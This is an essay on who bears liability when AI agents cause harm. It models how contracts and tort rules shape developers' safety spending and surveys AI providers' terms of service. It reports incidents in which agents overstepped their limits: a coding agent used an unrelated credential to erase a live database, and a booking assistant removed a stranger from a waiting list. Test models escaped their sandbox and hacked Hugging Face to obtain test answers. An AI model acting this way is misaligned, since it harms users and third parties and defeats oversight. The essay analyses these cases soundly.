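# How shifting blame to end users affects developers' incentives to make AI agents safe

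## Who can be made to pay when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying a bill, booking a class or deleting a file, rather than only producing text. When one of those actions goes wrong, someone loses money, data or a place in a queue. The loss stays with them unless the law or a contract makes someone else pay. Shifting the loss through liability rules also changes behaviour, because a party that expects to pay for a harm has an added reason to prevent it.

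### The parties and what each controls

The developer is the company that builds the model, or the agent around it, and chooses its safeguards. The deployer is a business that offers or runs an agent built on a developer's model. The user is the person or business that gives the agent its task. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the developer or deployer.

In practice, the chain of parties who might be liable can be longer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud company that hosts the model, and gives the difficult example of a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and then harms another firm.

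The developer controls what ships with the product. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) lists the training data, the extent of the training, the model's design and its built-in safeguards. Training largely determines whether a model will exploit a security hole it finds. Whoever writes the agent software also decides whether the agent must ask before deleting something and whether users can undo its actions. Some actions on other people's websites can't be undone, however.

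In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) says that deployers control which tasks an agent does, which systems and passwords it can reach, and who approves and monitors its work. Hennis gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent edit the customer database and tells it to clean up duplicate entries. The agent merges two entries that should have stayed separate and wipes out one customer's history. The developer is responsible for the merging logic if it was faulty, while the deployer is responsible for giving the agent editing access without a review step.

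That leaves the user to instruct the agent and check its work. The Australian government's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency (ASD 2026) advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, not give them broad access, and review and approve what they do. This is a fair amount to ask of people who got an agent so they wouldn't have to think about the task. Third parties can only secure their own systems, if they have any.

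### Three ways the loss can fall

In the simplest case, the harm falls on the user. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used to test changes, when it hit a problem with a password or key. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a credential for PocketOS's cloud host, and with it erased the storage volume holding the live database. PocketOS was both the user and the victim, so its contracts with its suppliers strongly affect whether it can recover any of its losses.

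An agent can also do roughly what its user wanted and harm a stranger in the process. In August 2026 Australian media reported on a man they called Andrew, who had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age, the assistant bypassed the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check who was cancelling a place, so the agent was able to remove another customer, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Andrew asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it could not.

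Andrew ran his agent on OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's software for connecting a model to websites, calendars and payment services. The model was reportedly Anthropic's Claude. Steinberger told Information Age that the newest models from the top laboratories will usually refuse this kind of behaviour, and that any other agent software could have produced the same result. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, faulted OpenClaw for giving a model so many tools without strong guardrails, and the gym's system for having no authorisation checks. Andrew set up the agent for himself, so there was no separate deployer, and he controlled both its permissions and its instructions.

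This story calls for some caution because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted his account. In a notice published on 11 August, ASD stressed that the user had not explicitly approved the removal, but it relied on the ABC's news report, so the notice does not independently confirm the story. The incident is still a useful illustration because it could happen with an ordinary agent and an ordinary request.

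The last case involves no user. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it applies to released models so that it could measure the tested models' full ability. It had also missed and failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's own technical report. OpenAI built the models, set the task, chose the permissions and did the monitoring, so there was no user who could have been more careful. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test, after a configuration error gave the model internet access.

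| | PocketOS database | Fitness-class booking | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic (model), the maker of Cursor (agent) | Reportedly Anthropic (model), OpenClaw (agent) | OpenAI |
| Who ran the agent and set its task | PocketOS | Andrew | OpenAI |
| Who lost | PocketOS | Another gym customer | Hugging Face |

One incident can harm two kinds of victim. If the car-rental firms that depend on PocketOS lost bookings when the database was deleted, they were third parties, with different rights from PocketOS itself.

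### The rules that move the loss

Under negligence, the default rule in American law, a victim recovers only by showing that the developer, deployer or user failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The Learned Hand test is one way to decide what care is reasonable. It compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a confirmation step costs $100,000 to build and would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million loss. The expected saving is $500,000, so leaving the step out is negligent.

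Strict liability drops the question of care: whoever falls under the rule pays for the harm they caused, however careful they were.

Product liability makes a producer pay for harm that a defect in its product caused. In the United States, producers are strictly liable for manufacturing flaws, but they are generally liable for design flaws only if they could reasonably have made the product safer. They also have a duty to warn. Herbosch points out that most harmful AI outputs come from training, which courts are likely to treat as design, so American product liability for AI agents ends up close to negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, goes further. Hennis explains that it treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury,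 damage to property and the loss of data that the victim does not use for work, so it does not cover the loss of PocketOS's database or of a place in a gym class.

Contracts can shift liability from where the law places it. In a disclaimer, the seller denies responsibility for how the product performs. A liability cap limits the damages the seller can owe. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal claims.

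These terms bind only the people who agreed to them, so their effect depends on who the victim is. A disclaimer or a cap can stop a company like PocketOS from recovering its loss. The gym customer who lost a place had no agreement with Anthropic or OpenClaw, so a disclaimer does not protect them from that customer's claim. If Andrew had accepted an indemnity, though, he could still have to reimburse them for what they paid the customer. In the Hugging Face breach, no user had agreed to terms that could shift the loss away from OpenAI.

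### The least-cost avoider

In law and economics, which evaluates legal rules by the behaviour they encourage, the standard view is that the least-cost avoider should pay. This is the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a developer can remove a risk for a dollar per customer, and each customer would need an hour of checking to do the same, the developer should bear the loss, and will then spend the dollar to prevent it.

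Herbosch argues that for AI agents this party is usually the developer. The developer makes the choices that create or remove the risk, and can spread the cost of safety across its customers through its prices. The systems are also so opaque that hardly anyone else could find a defect, let alone repair it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios much the same about the leading laboratories. She added that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share of the responsibility when their choices contribute to the harm.

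Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risks. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool knowing its error rate is in a good position to prevent harm, and so is someone who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. On this view, a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision. If developers had to pay for every misuse, they might hold back tools that are imperfect but still worth having.

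In the gym booking case, the test's answer depends on whether one counts the cost of preventing this harm or of preventing all harms like it. The cheapest single fix was probably an authorisation check in the booking software, whose maker is outside the chain of developer, deployer and user. But that check protects one booking system, whereas a model that leaves strangers' reservations alone protects every site its agents visit. Andrew could have asked to see the agent's plan before it acted, which is easy to do once but tedious every morning. The developer therefore looks considerably better placed to prevent the larger class of harms.

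### What US officials and lawyers said in autumn 2026

The Trump administration preferred liability to new regulation, and within ten days two of its senior officials had described that liability in different ways.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports developer liability. He told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). In a later CNBC interview, he rejected any "liability shield" for the laboratories and called the Hugging Face breach the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

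Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, objected at a Reuters event on 25 September to describing agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", Ferguson said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads this as a warning to any company that runs agents, which will need logs of who authorised each task and with what permissions. Hennis writes that Reuters took the remarks as aimed at developers who instruct agents, but argues that the same reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, who will often be a member of the deployer's own staff.

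Ferguson's record fits the broader reading. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that a developer should not be held responsible for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC later withdrew its order against Rytr.

Under both positions, OpenAI is responsible for the Hugging Face breach, because it was both the creator and the source of the instruction. By early October there were reports that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety. The positions differ on the gym booking. Under Bessent's principle, the makers of the model and the agent are responsible. Under Ferguson's, Andrew is responsible, or perhaps nobody is, since Andrew asked about moving up the list and never told the agent to cancel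 a stranger's place. A rule that holds whoever gave the instruction responsible works badly when the harm comes from the agent going beyond that instruction.

It is also doubtful how far existing law can make anyone pay for the harm an AI agent causes. The Bloomberg article *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts are unsure whether current cybersecurity and product-liability law is strong enough, and that there are few precedents on who pays or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

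The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a system. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that a standard written for human perpetrators may not fit AI agents. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who told Bloomberg that an agent might do what the law would punish as a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

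Weil's gap is real but narrower than the quotation suggests. It exists when nobody intended the break-in and the developer, deployer and user all took reasonable care. Neither hacking law nor negligence then applies, so the victim bears the loss. The gym booking comes much closer to fitting this gap than the Hugging Face breach does. The breach probably falls outside it, because missed warning signs are the kind of evidence a negligence claim needs, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

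Other lawyers think the older rules can be adapted. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm praised the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, as flexible enough for new situations, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers on their own initiative if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the norms for all of these are still forming. Lior was more hopeful about proof, saying that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

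That inference gets harder as agents hand work to other agents. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on a task that one agent splits among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything. Weinstock and two colleagues propose classifying AI systems the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner who can answer for them. Farrar offers the Hugging Face breach as a version of the wolf, a dangerous system without an identifiable owner. That seems wrong, because although OpenAI lost control of its models for a while, their ownership was never in question.

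Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would set by law who bears the loss, but none has passed. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, "especially for AI model developers".

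## How liability changes what a developer spends on safety

A gap in liability matters only if closing it would make developers behave differently. Developers already have some reason to protect their users, because people pay less for an agent if they expect it to lose them money. Algebra shows when this commercial pressure can substitute for liability.

### The developer's choice

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, begins with someone who can spend money to make an accident less likely. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best amount for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm.

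A developer of AI agents faces the same trade-off, except that much of the harm falls on other people. Let x be the amount of safety work it does, c(x) the cost of that work, p(x) the probability of harm and H the size of the harm. The developer picks x to minimise

c(x) + w·p(x)·H

where w is the weight it puts on the harm. It will buy a safeguard if w times the harm prevented is at least the safeguard's cost. This is the Learned Hand test with w added. At w = 1 the developer makes the choice that is best for society. At w = 0.2 it turns down any safeguard that prevents less than five dollars of harm per dollar spent.

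For harm to users,

w = s + (1 − s)λ

Here s is the developer's share, the fraction of the expected harm that it must pay for by law and contract. Users bear the rest, and may respond by paying less or going elsewhere. The price pass-through, λ, is the fraction of users' expected loss that returns to the developer through these responses. Moving one percentage point of the expected harm from the developer to users therefore lowers w by (1 − λ) of a point.

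Third parties don't buy the agent, so the market carries their losses back to the developer only if its users have to pay for them:

w = s + λσu

The user's legal share is u, and σ is the part of that share the user can pay. The victim bears the rest. If the law makes neither the developer nor the user liable, w is zero no matter how well informed buyers are. Some users gain from the harm, as Andrew did when his agent removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list.

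Both formulas assume that the developer can pay what it owes, and they set aside what users do to protect themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 100,000 users, and each year 2 per cent of them lose $2,000 because of something it does. The expected harm is $4 million a year, or $40 per user. The developer could add a confirmation step before large payments, an undo feature, and a second model that checks every action. Each safeguard would halve the remaining harm.

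| Safeguard, in the order added | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Lowest w at which the developer buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | $0.3m | $2.0m | 0.15 |
| Undo feature | $0.6m | $1.0m | 0.60 |
| Checking model | $0.7m | $0.5m | 1.40 |

The confirmation step and the undo feature are worth buying. Together they cost $0.9 million and leave $1.0 million of harm, for a total of $1.9 million. The checking model costs more than it saves, so even a developer that paid for every loss would leave it out. At the best level of safety, 500 users a year therefore still lose $2,000 each.

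Now suppose the developer's contract makes it pay for only a tenth of its users' losses, so s = 0.1. The result depends on λ.

| λ | w | Safeguards bought | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | None | $0 | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | Confirmation step | $0.3m | $2.0m | $2.3m |
| 1 | 1.00 | Confirmation step and undo feature | $0.9m | $1.0m | $1.9m |

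If none of users' losses come back to the developer (λ = 0), the contract leads the developer to drop both safeguards, which wastes $2.1 million a year. At λ = 0.3, the developer drops only the undo feature, which wastes $0.4 million a year. At λ = 1, the contract has no effect.

At λ = 0.3, the contract still reduces the developer's costs, from $1.9 million under full liability to $1.04 million: $0.3 million for the confirmation step, $0.2 million in compensation and $0.54 million in lower prices or lost sales. Users, who would recover all their losses under full liability, bear $1.26 million under the contract. At λ = 1, the contract would save the developer nothing except possibly some legal fees.

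A cut in liability can also leave safety spending unchanged, because the developer buys each safeguard whole or not at all. With λ at 0.3, lowering s from 0.3 to 0.1 takes w from 0.51 to 0.37, and the developer buys only the confirmation step either way. If s starts at 0.5, so that w is 0.65, the same contract leads the developer to drop the undo feature. Under most contracts, developers keep cheap safeguards that prevent a lot of harm. They are more likely to drop safeguards whose benefits only modestly exceed their cost.

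### When shifting the loss to users changes nothing

The result at λ = 1 is a version of an argument in Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), in which a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's land. Going from two steers to three destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. The third steer costs him the same under either rule, so the herd is the same size. Coase assumes that the two can bargain at no cost.

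Users don't negotiate with a developer over each safeguard, but the price they pay can have the same effect. *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (Hamada, 1976) is an early treatment of the case where the victim is the customer. It assumes that consumers have perfect information about risk. Such buyers care about the full price, which is the market price plus the losses they expect to bear.

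Leaving out the agent's other costs, suppose the developer in the example pays for none of the losses. An agent without safeguards then has a price of $0 and an expected loss of $40. Adding the confirmation step changes these to $3 and $20, adding the undo feature as well changes them to $9 and $10, and adding the checking model too changes them to $16 and $5. Informed buyers choose the agent with the lowest total, $19, which has the confirmation step and the undo feature. A developer that sells anything else loses them to a competitor. Changing the developer's share of the losses changes the price but not the safeguards. If the law makes the developer pay for all losses, the developer charges $19 and the user expects to lose nothing. Under the contract with s = 0.1, the price is $10 and the user expects to lose $9.

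The result concerns the developer's incentives, so users may still prefer one contract to another. Under the contract with s = 0.1, everyone saves $9 on the price, but 500 people a year lose $1,800 each. The savings and losses balance on average, but a person who would struggle to replace $1,800 might prefer to pay the extra $9.

The irrelevance result is correct, but it depends on many assumptions. The most important is that buyers can tell how safe each particular product is. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why with the example of restaurants. Suppose diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. They eat out less because they know the risk, but a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for it, so it has no reason to clean.

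The same could happen with AI agents. Every user might know that agents lose people an average of $40 a year and refuse to pay much for any of them. A developer that spent $3 per user on the confirmation step would save each user $20 and earn nothing for it. Although users know the average loss, λ is zero because it measures how the price responds when one developer changes its own product. A trustworthy test of each agent might raise λ, but general publicity about the dangers of AI agents doesn't.

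Buyers also have to judge the size of the risk correctly. Developers could sell cautious users a warranty that covers their losses, but people who underestimate a risk see a warranty as poor value, according to Shavell's survey. In the example, full cover would add $9 to the price of the contract with s = 0.1. Users who believe the risk is a third of its true size would value that cover at $3 and decline it.

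Even perfect information isn't always enough. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. The businesses pay for any accidents and know how safe the model is. The supplier does its safety work first and then negotiates a fee with each business, so it gains from safety only through those fees. If it charges a flat fee on top of its running costs, its share of the businesses' gain equals its bargaining power.

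With bargaining power of one half, λ in the worked example would be about 0.5. A developer with no liability would then skip the undo feature, even though every buyer could see it was missing. Tsoy finds that the businesses may be collectively willing to pay for more safety than they get, but each bargains separately.

In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the supplier liable for accidents and gets a similar outcome, probably because a liable supplier asks for a higher fee, passing part of the cost back to its customers. That should worry supporters of developer liability, because raising s may raise w by less than the formula implies where large customers negotiate their fees. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and leaves out catastrophes.

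Differences between buyers can also distort spending on safety. A developer that charges everyone the same price cares most about the customers who are close to leaving, and they may have much more or much less to lose than the rest. *The Influence of Product Liability on Vertical Product Differentiation* (Baumann, Friehe and Rasch, 2015) studies two competing firms whose buyers can see exactly how safe each product is. One firm sells a cheap, less safe product to people with little to lose, and the other sells a safer one at a higher price. Each firm's expected damages depend on which buyers it attracts, so liability can affect which products the firms offer even when buyers are fully informed about safety.

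For AI agents, λ = 1 is therefore best treated as a limiting case. A bank that tests an agent for months before signing a negotiated contract might come fairly close to it, but someone who installs an agent to book gym classes probably doesn't.

### Harm to people who never bought the agent

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) gives the best theoretical case for making users liable. It models a competitive market for a dangerous product, such as a gun or a lawnmower. In the model, the manufacturer and the user can both reduce the risk to strangers, and buyers can see how safe each product is.

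Hay and Spier show that liability should fall on users alone if they can pay for all the harm they cause. A user who expects to pay takes care, wants a safe product, and buys it only if it is worth its full cost to society. In the formula, s is 0 and u, σ and λ are all 1, so w is 1. Making the manufacturer liable instead would give it the same incentive to build a safe product, but users would lose their reason to be careful.

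The argument fails when users are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. They then care too little about safety, and the market supplies the cheap, dangerous product they want. Hay and Spier note that wealthy users behave much the same way if victims can rarely hold them responsible. Victims of AI agents seem likely to have this difficulty. A gym customer whose name disappears from a waiting list, for example, may never find out that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was.

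Hay and Spier's remedy is residual liability, under which the user pays as much as possible and the producer pays the rest. Their proof shows that the producer's choice of safety depends on the total it and the user will pay, so w returns to 1 once that total equals the whole harm. Users still take too little care, because they can lose less than the harm they might cause. But if all users are alike, no other way of dividing strict liability does better.

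An indemnity from the user can lead to nearly the same place, because the developer ends up with whatever the user can't pay.

All of this assumes that buyers can tell how safe an agent is. When they can't, residual liability gives w = (1 − σ) + λσ. Suppose the $4.0 million of harm in the worked example falls on strangers and λ is 0.3.

| Who is liable | Users can pay a quarter of the harm | Users can pay all of it |
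|---|---|---|
| Only the user | w = 0.075: no safeguards | w = 0.30: confirmation step |
| The user first, the developer for the shortfall | w = 0.825: confirmation step and undo feature | w = 0.30: confirmation step |
| Only the developer | w = 1.00: confirmation step and undo feature | w = 1.00: confirmation step and undo feature |

Residual liability works well only when users are too poor to pay the full damages, because the developer covers only the shortfall. Very large customers can pay in full, but they can probably inspect what they buy. The worrying case is a medium-sized business that can pay a judgment but signs the developer's standard contract without any way to test the agent.

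Hay and Spier also find cases in which residual liability does more harm than good, even when buyers know exactly how safe a product is. In one example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99 per cent cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1 per cent cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. No buyer can pay damages, and nobody can make the product safer. If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is the right result, because even the harmful buyers value the product at a cent more than its cost plus the harm.

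Under residual liability, the manufacturer must add the average harm of $3 to its price, which raises it to $13. Harmless buyers leave at that price, so it then has to rise to $310, and only people who hurt others still buy. If harmful users are instead the first to leave when the price rises, residual liability works better than user-only liability.

The example works only if the manufacturer cannot tell the two groups apart. That is realistic for guns, but less so for AI agents that run on the developer's own servers. There, the developer can often see what users ask for, and can charge more for risky tasks or refuse them. It has much less control over a model that people download and run themselves.

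Another problem arises when some users can pay damages and others can't, and only they know which group they belong to. In the worked example, safeguards cost $9 per user and the remaining harm is $10, so a developer under residual liability wants to charge $19 to a user who can't pay damages and $9 to one who can. Users who can't pay will then claim that they can. Competing developers separate the two groups wastefully, by offering solvent users an agent with so many safeguards that it costs $19 to provide. People who will never pay damages have no reason to want it at that price. Hay and Spier conclude that user-only liability is better if few users are insolvent, and residual liability if many are.

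The paper's model ignores the cost of lawsuits and includes only one manufacturer. The paper leaves open whether the makers or sellers of the fertiliser, the diesel fuel and the rented truck should all have been liable for the Oklahoma City bombing. The same question arises whenever one company's agent runs on another company's AI model.

### Negligence and strict liability

So far, the developer has paid its share of the harm however careful it was. Now suppose the rule is negligence, and a court decides that reasonable care requires both the confirmation step and the undo feature. A developer that buys both spends $0.9 million and owes nothing. If it leaves out the undo feature, it spends $0.3 million and owes $2.0 million. It will buy both even if λ is zero, so negligence leads to the same safeguards as strict liability if the court is well informed.

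Negligence may also preserve safety incentives better than strict liability when contracts limit damages. With λ at zero, a developer under strict liability keeps the undo feature only if it must pay at least 60 per cent of users' losses. Under negligence, 30 per cent is enough, because the feature removes the whole $2.0 million bill instead of halving it. This advantage disappears if courts make a careless developer pay only for the $1.0 million of extra harm that the undo feature would have prevented. Shavell's survey discusses both ways of measuring the harm. Neither rule gives the developer enough reason to keep the feature if a contract leaves users with a tenth of their damages.

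Negligence is harder to apply than strict liability because the court must not only measure the harm but also work out which safeguards were worth having and check whether the developer had them. If courts are known to expect only the confirmation step, the developer will add only that step unless λ is at least 0.6. If nobody can predict what courts will expect, Shavell's survey finds that developers tend to take more precautions than they should, so the developer might buy the checking model just to be safe. Both underspending and overspending on safety are plausible for AI agents.

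The two rules also have different effects on how much people use the product, which is the main subject of Shavell's 1980 paper. His example is a taxi firm whose drivers take reasonable care but still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence the firm doesn't pay for those accidents, so fares don't cover their cost and people take too many taxis. Strict liability makes the firm pay, which raises fares, so people take fewer.

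Suppose again that strangers suffer the harm from the agent in the worked example. The price is $9 under negligence and $19 under strict liability. Someone who values the agent at $15 will buy it under negligence, even though it costs society $19. Each such purchase wastes $4, and no court would find the developer or the user careless.

When the victims are the buyers, the outcome depends on what they know. Shavell found the following for accidents that only the seller can prevent.

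| What buyers know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of each seller's product | Right safety, right amount of use | Right safety, right amount of use | Right safety, right amount of use |
| Only the average risk | Right safety, right amount of use | Right safety, right amount of use | Too little safety |
| They misjudge the average risk | Right safety, right amount of use | Right safety, wrong amount of use | Too little safety, wrong amount of use |

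Strict liability works in every case where money can make good the loss, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. Money can't make good a death, and Shavell notes that a diner who underestimates the chance of fatal food poisoning will eat out too often even under strict liability.

The table also leaves out anything victims could do to avoid harm. If their behaviour affects the risk, strict liability needs a defence for the seller when the victim was careless, and even that is imperfect. In Shavell's example, the price of a power mower may include the expected cost of accidents, but once a man has bought it, he has no reason to mow less often if the manufacturer pays for his injuries. An agent on a flat monthly subscription is similar, since one more task costs the user nothing. If the developer charges by the task, the price can include the expected cost of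 harm from each one.

No liability rule can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the entire loss. Shavell suggests that strict liability suits unusual activities that endanger people going about their normal lives, which helps explain why the law applies it to explosives and wild animals. Sending an agent to act on other people's websites arguably fits this description today, and the customer waiting for a gym class was doing something ordinary. The argument will weaken as agents become common.

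The last difference is probably the most important for AI. Under negligence, developers neglect anything that courts leave out of the standard of care, and Shavell gives research into safety technology as an example. A court can ask why an agent had no undo feature, but it can hardly decide how much a laboratory should have spent looking for a safeguard that nobody has invented.

Suppose that, in the worked example, $0.2 million of research would produce a nearly free way to halve the remaining $1.0 million of harm. A developer under strict liability would save $0.5 million, so it would fund the research. A developer that has already met the negligence standard owes nothing for the remaining harm. It would fund the research only if λ were at least 0.4, or if it had some reason besides money.

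## What terms of service transfer to the user

In the worked example, a contract left the developer paying a tenth of its users' losses. Real terms of service leave developers paying close to that share, and sometimes less.

Providers' terms are also very alike. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two people answered 59 questions about each company's documents, 21 in all, and then resolved their disagreements. All six companies make the user liable for the service's inputs and outputs, particularly when a third party complains. None accepts liability for either, promises any level of accuracy, or tells users how to keep the output within the rules. The paper also cites work by Edwards and colleagues, who found much the same in 13 providers' terms for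 copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content.

Pandit and colleagues read the terms that applied to European consumers in November 2025. Since then, companies have added clauses written for agents.

### What each clause does

An "as is" clause removes the promises about quality that the law would otherwise imply in a sale. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), its contract with individual users in the United States, disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose. If an agent fails, its user can't easily argue that OpenAI broke a promise, so they have to prove something harder, such as negligence. This lowers s by an amount that depends on how hard negligence is to prove.

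Other clauses cover the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions of its agents, which it calls dots. Users must also set limits, review what the agent does, watch their accounts and report payment errors to their bank. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026. A similar change took effect nine days later at the social network X, whose *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) describe users as responsible for "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

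Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) already made users responsible for all of Claude's actions, while warning that these actions may not "operate as you intended". This goes further than Ferguson's principle that whoever gives the instruction should answer for it, because the user is also responsible when the agent departs from the instruction. This is partly reasonable, since the user decides what the agent can access. But if an agent with sensible permissions does something nobody asked for, the user bears the loss despite having had little chance to prevent it. The clause also allows the developer to argue in any negligence case that the user agreed to supervise the agent and didn't.

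Terms of service also cap companies' liability to users. OpenAI limits what it can owe a consumer to the last 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more. Anthropic's limit is six months' fees or $100. Loyal Agents, a research project on the duties AI companies accept towards users, found in April 2026 that Google's was 12 months' fees or $200. X's was six months' fees or $100 before the October revision, according to ConductAtlas.

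If a subscriber who pays $20 a month loses $2,000, as in the worked example, OpenAI would owe at most $240 and Anthropic at most $120, so s is at most 0.12 for OpenAI and 0.06 for Anthropic. For a $50,000 loss, s is below 0.005 for both. The true values are probably lower still, because OpenAI's terms exclude compensation for lost profits and lost data, and Anthropic's exclude even direct losses. Anthropic's cap therefore seems to matter only where a court won't enforce that wider exclusion.

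A cap also affects which safeguards reduce the compensation a developer owes. Suppose the undo feature halves the size of each loss, from $2,000 to $1,000. The developer still owes $240 per victim, so the feature saves it no compensation. A confirmation step that halves the number of losses would halve the bill. The law therefore gives developers some reason to make accidents rarer, but only the market gives them a reason to make big accidents smaller. This makes a cap a bad fit for agents with access to bank accounts and live databases, where a single accident can be very large.

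There is a decent argument for capping liability, but it doesn't justify setting the cap at a few months' fees. The customer knows whether the agent will be used on holiday photos or on a database worth $5 million, but a developer selling a $20 subscription doesn't. Without a cap, the price would have to cover the average loss, so customers with little at stake would pay for those with a lot. Developers could avoid this by letting customers declare what is at stake and pay for more cover, as people do when they send a valuable parcel.

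Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers change how many people collect compensation from the developer, but not its underlying liability. OpenAI requires consumers to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account or use a small-claims court. X requires most users outside Europe to sue in Texas, and has users give up jury trials and class actions where the law allows. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, disputes go to the ordinary courts in San Francisco.

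In the worked example, 2,000 users a year lose money. With a cap of $240, the developer owes them up to $480,000 in total, which might be enough for a law firm to take the case. If users have to claim separately and only one in ten does (a guess that may be too high), the developer pays $48,000 and s drops from 0.12 to 0.012. OpenAI's terms reduce this effect slightly by having one arbitrator hear up to 50 claims together when 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days.

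Indemnities matter most when the agent harms someone other than the user. Anthropic's US consumer terms require every user to cover claims that arise from their use of the service or from its actions. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and other organisations. As with residual liability, the developer pays only what the user can't, so an indemnity most weakens the developer's incentive to make the agent safe when the user can pay in full. Few individuals could pay a large judgment, so the indemnities that matter for safety are probably the ones that businesses sign.

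### Rules that become defences

Developers also restrict what users may do with an agent. OpenAI bars consumers from using output about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as whether to give them credit or a job. xAI's terms for its Grok chatbot prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Loyal Agents. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic requires human oversight when a business offers legal, financial or employment tools to consumers.

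These rules may well prevent some harm. They also affect who pays when harm occurs, because a customer that breaks one can lose the developer's protection against copyright claims and may have to indemnify the developer. All six companies in Pandit and colleagues' study can also suspend or close a customer's account, and none explains which breaches lead to which penalty.

An agent can break a rule without the user asking it to. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using the service to gain unauthorised access to any system. Andrew's agent arguably gained such access when it cancelled a stranger's place at the gym. It is unclear whether that would count as a breach by the user, but a developer facing a claim would have an incentive to argue that it does. If that argument succeeded, the agent's misbehaviour would help to excuse the company that trained it.

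### Consumer and business contracts

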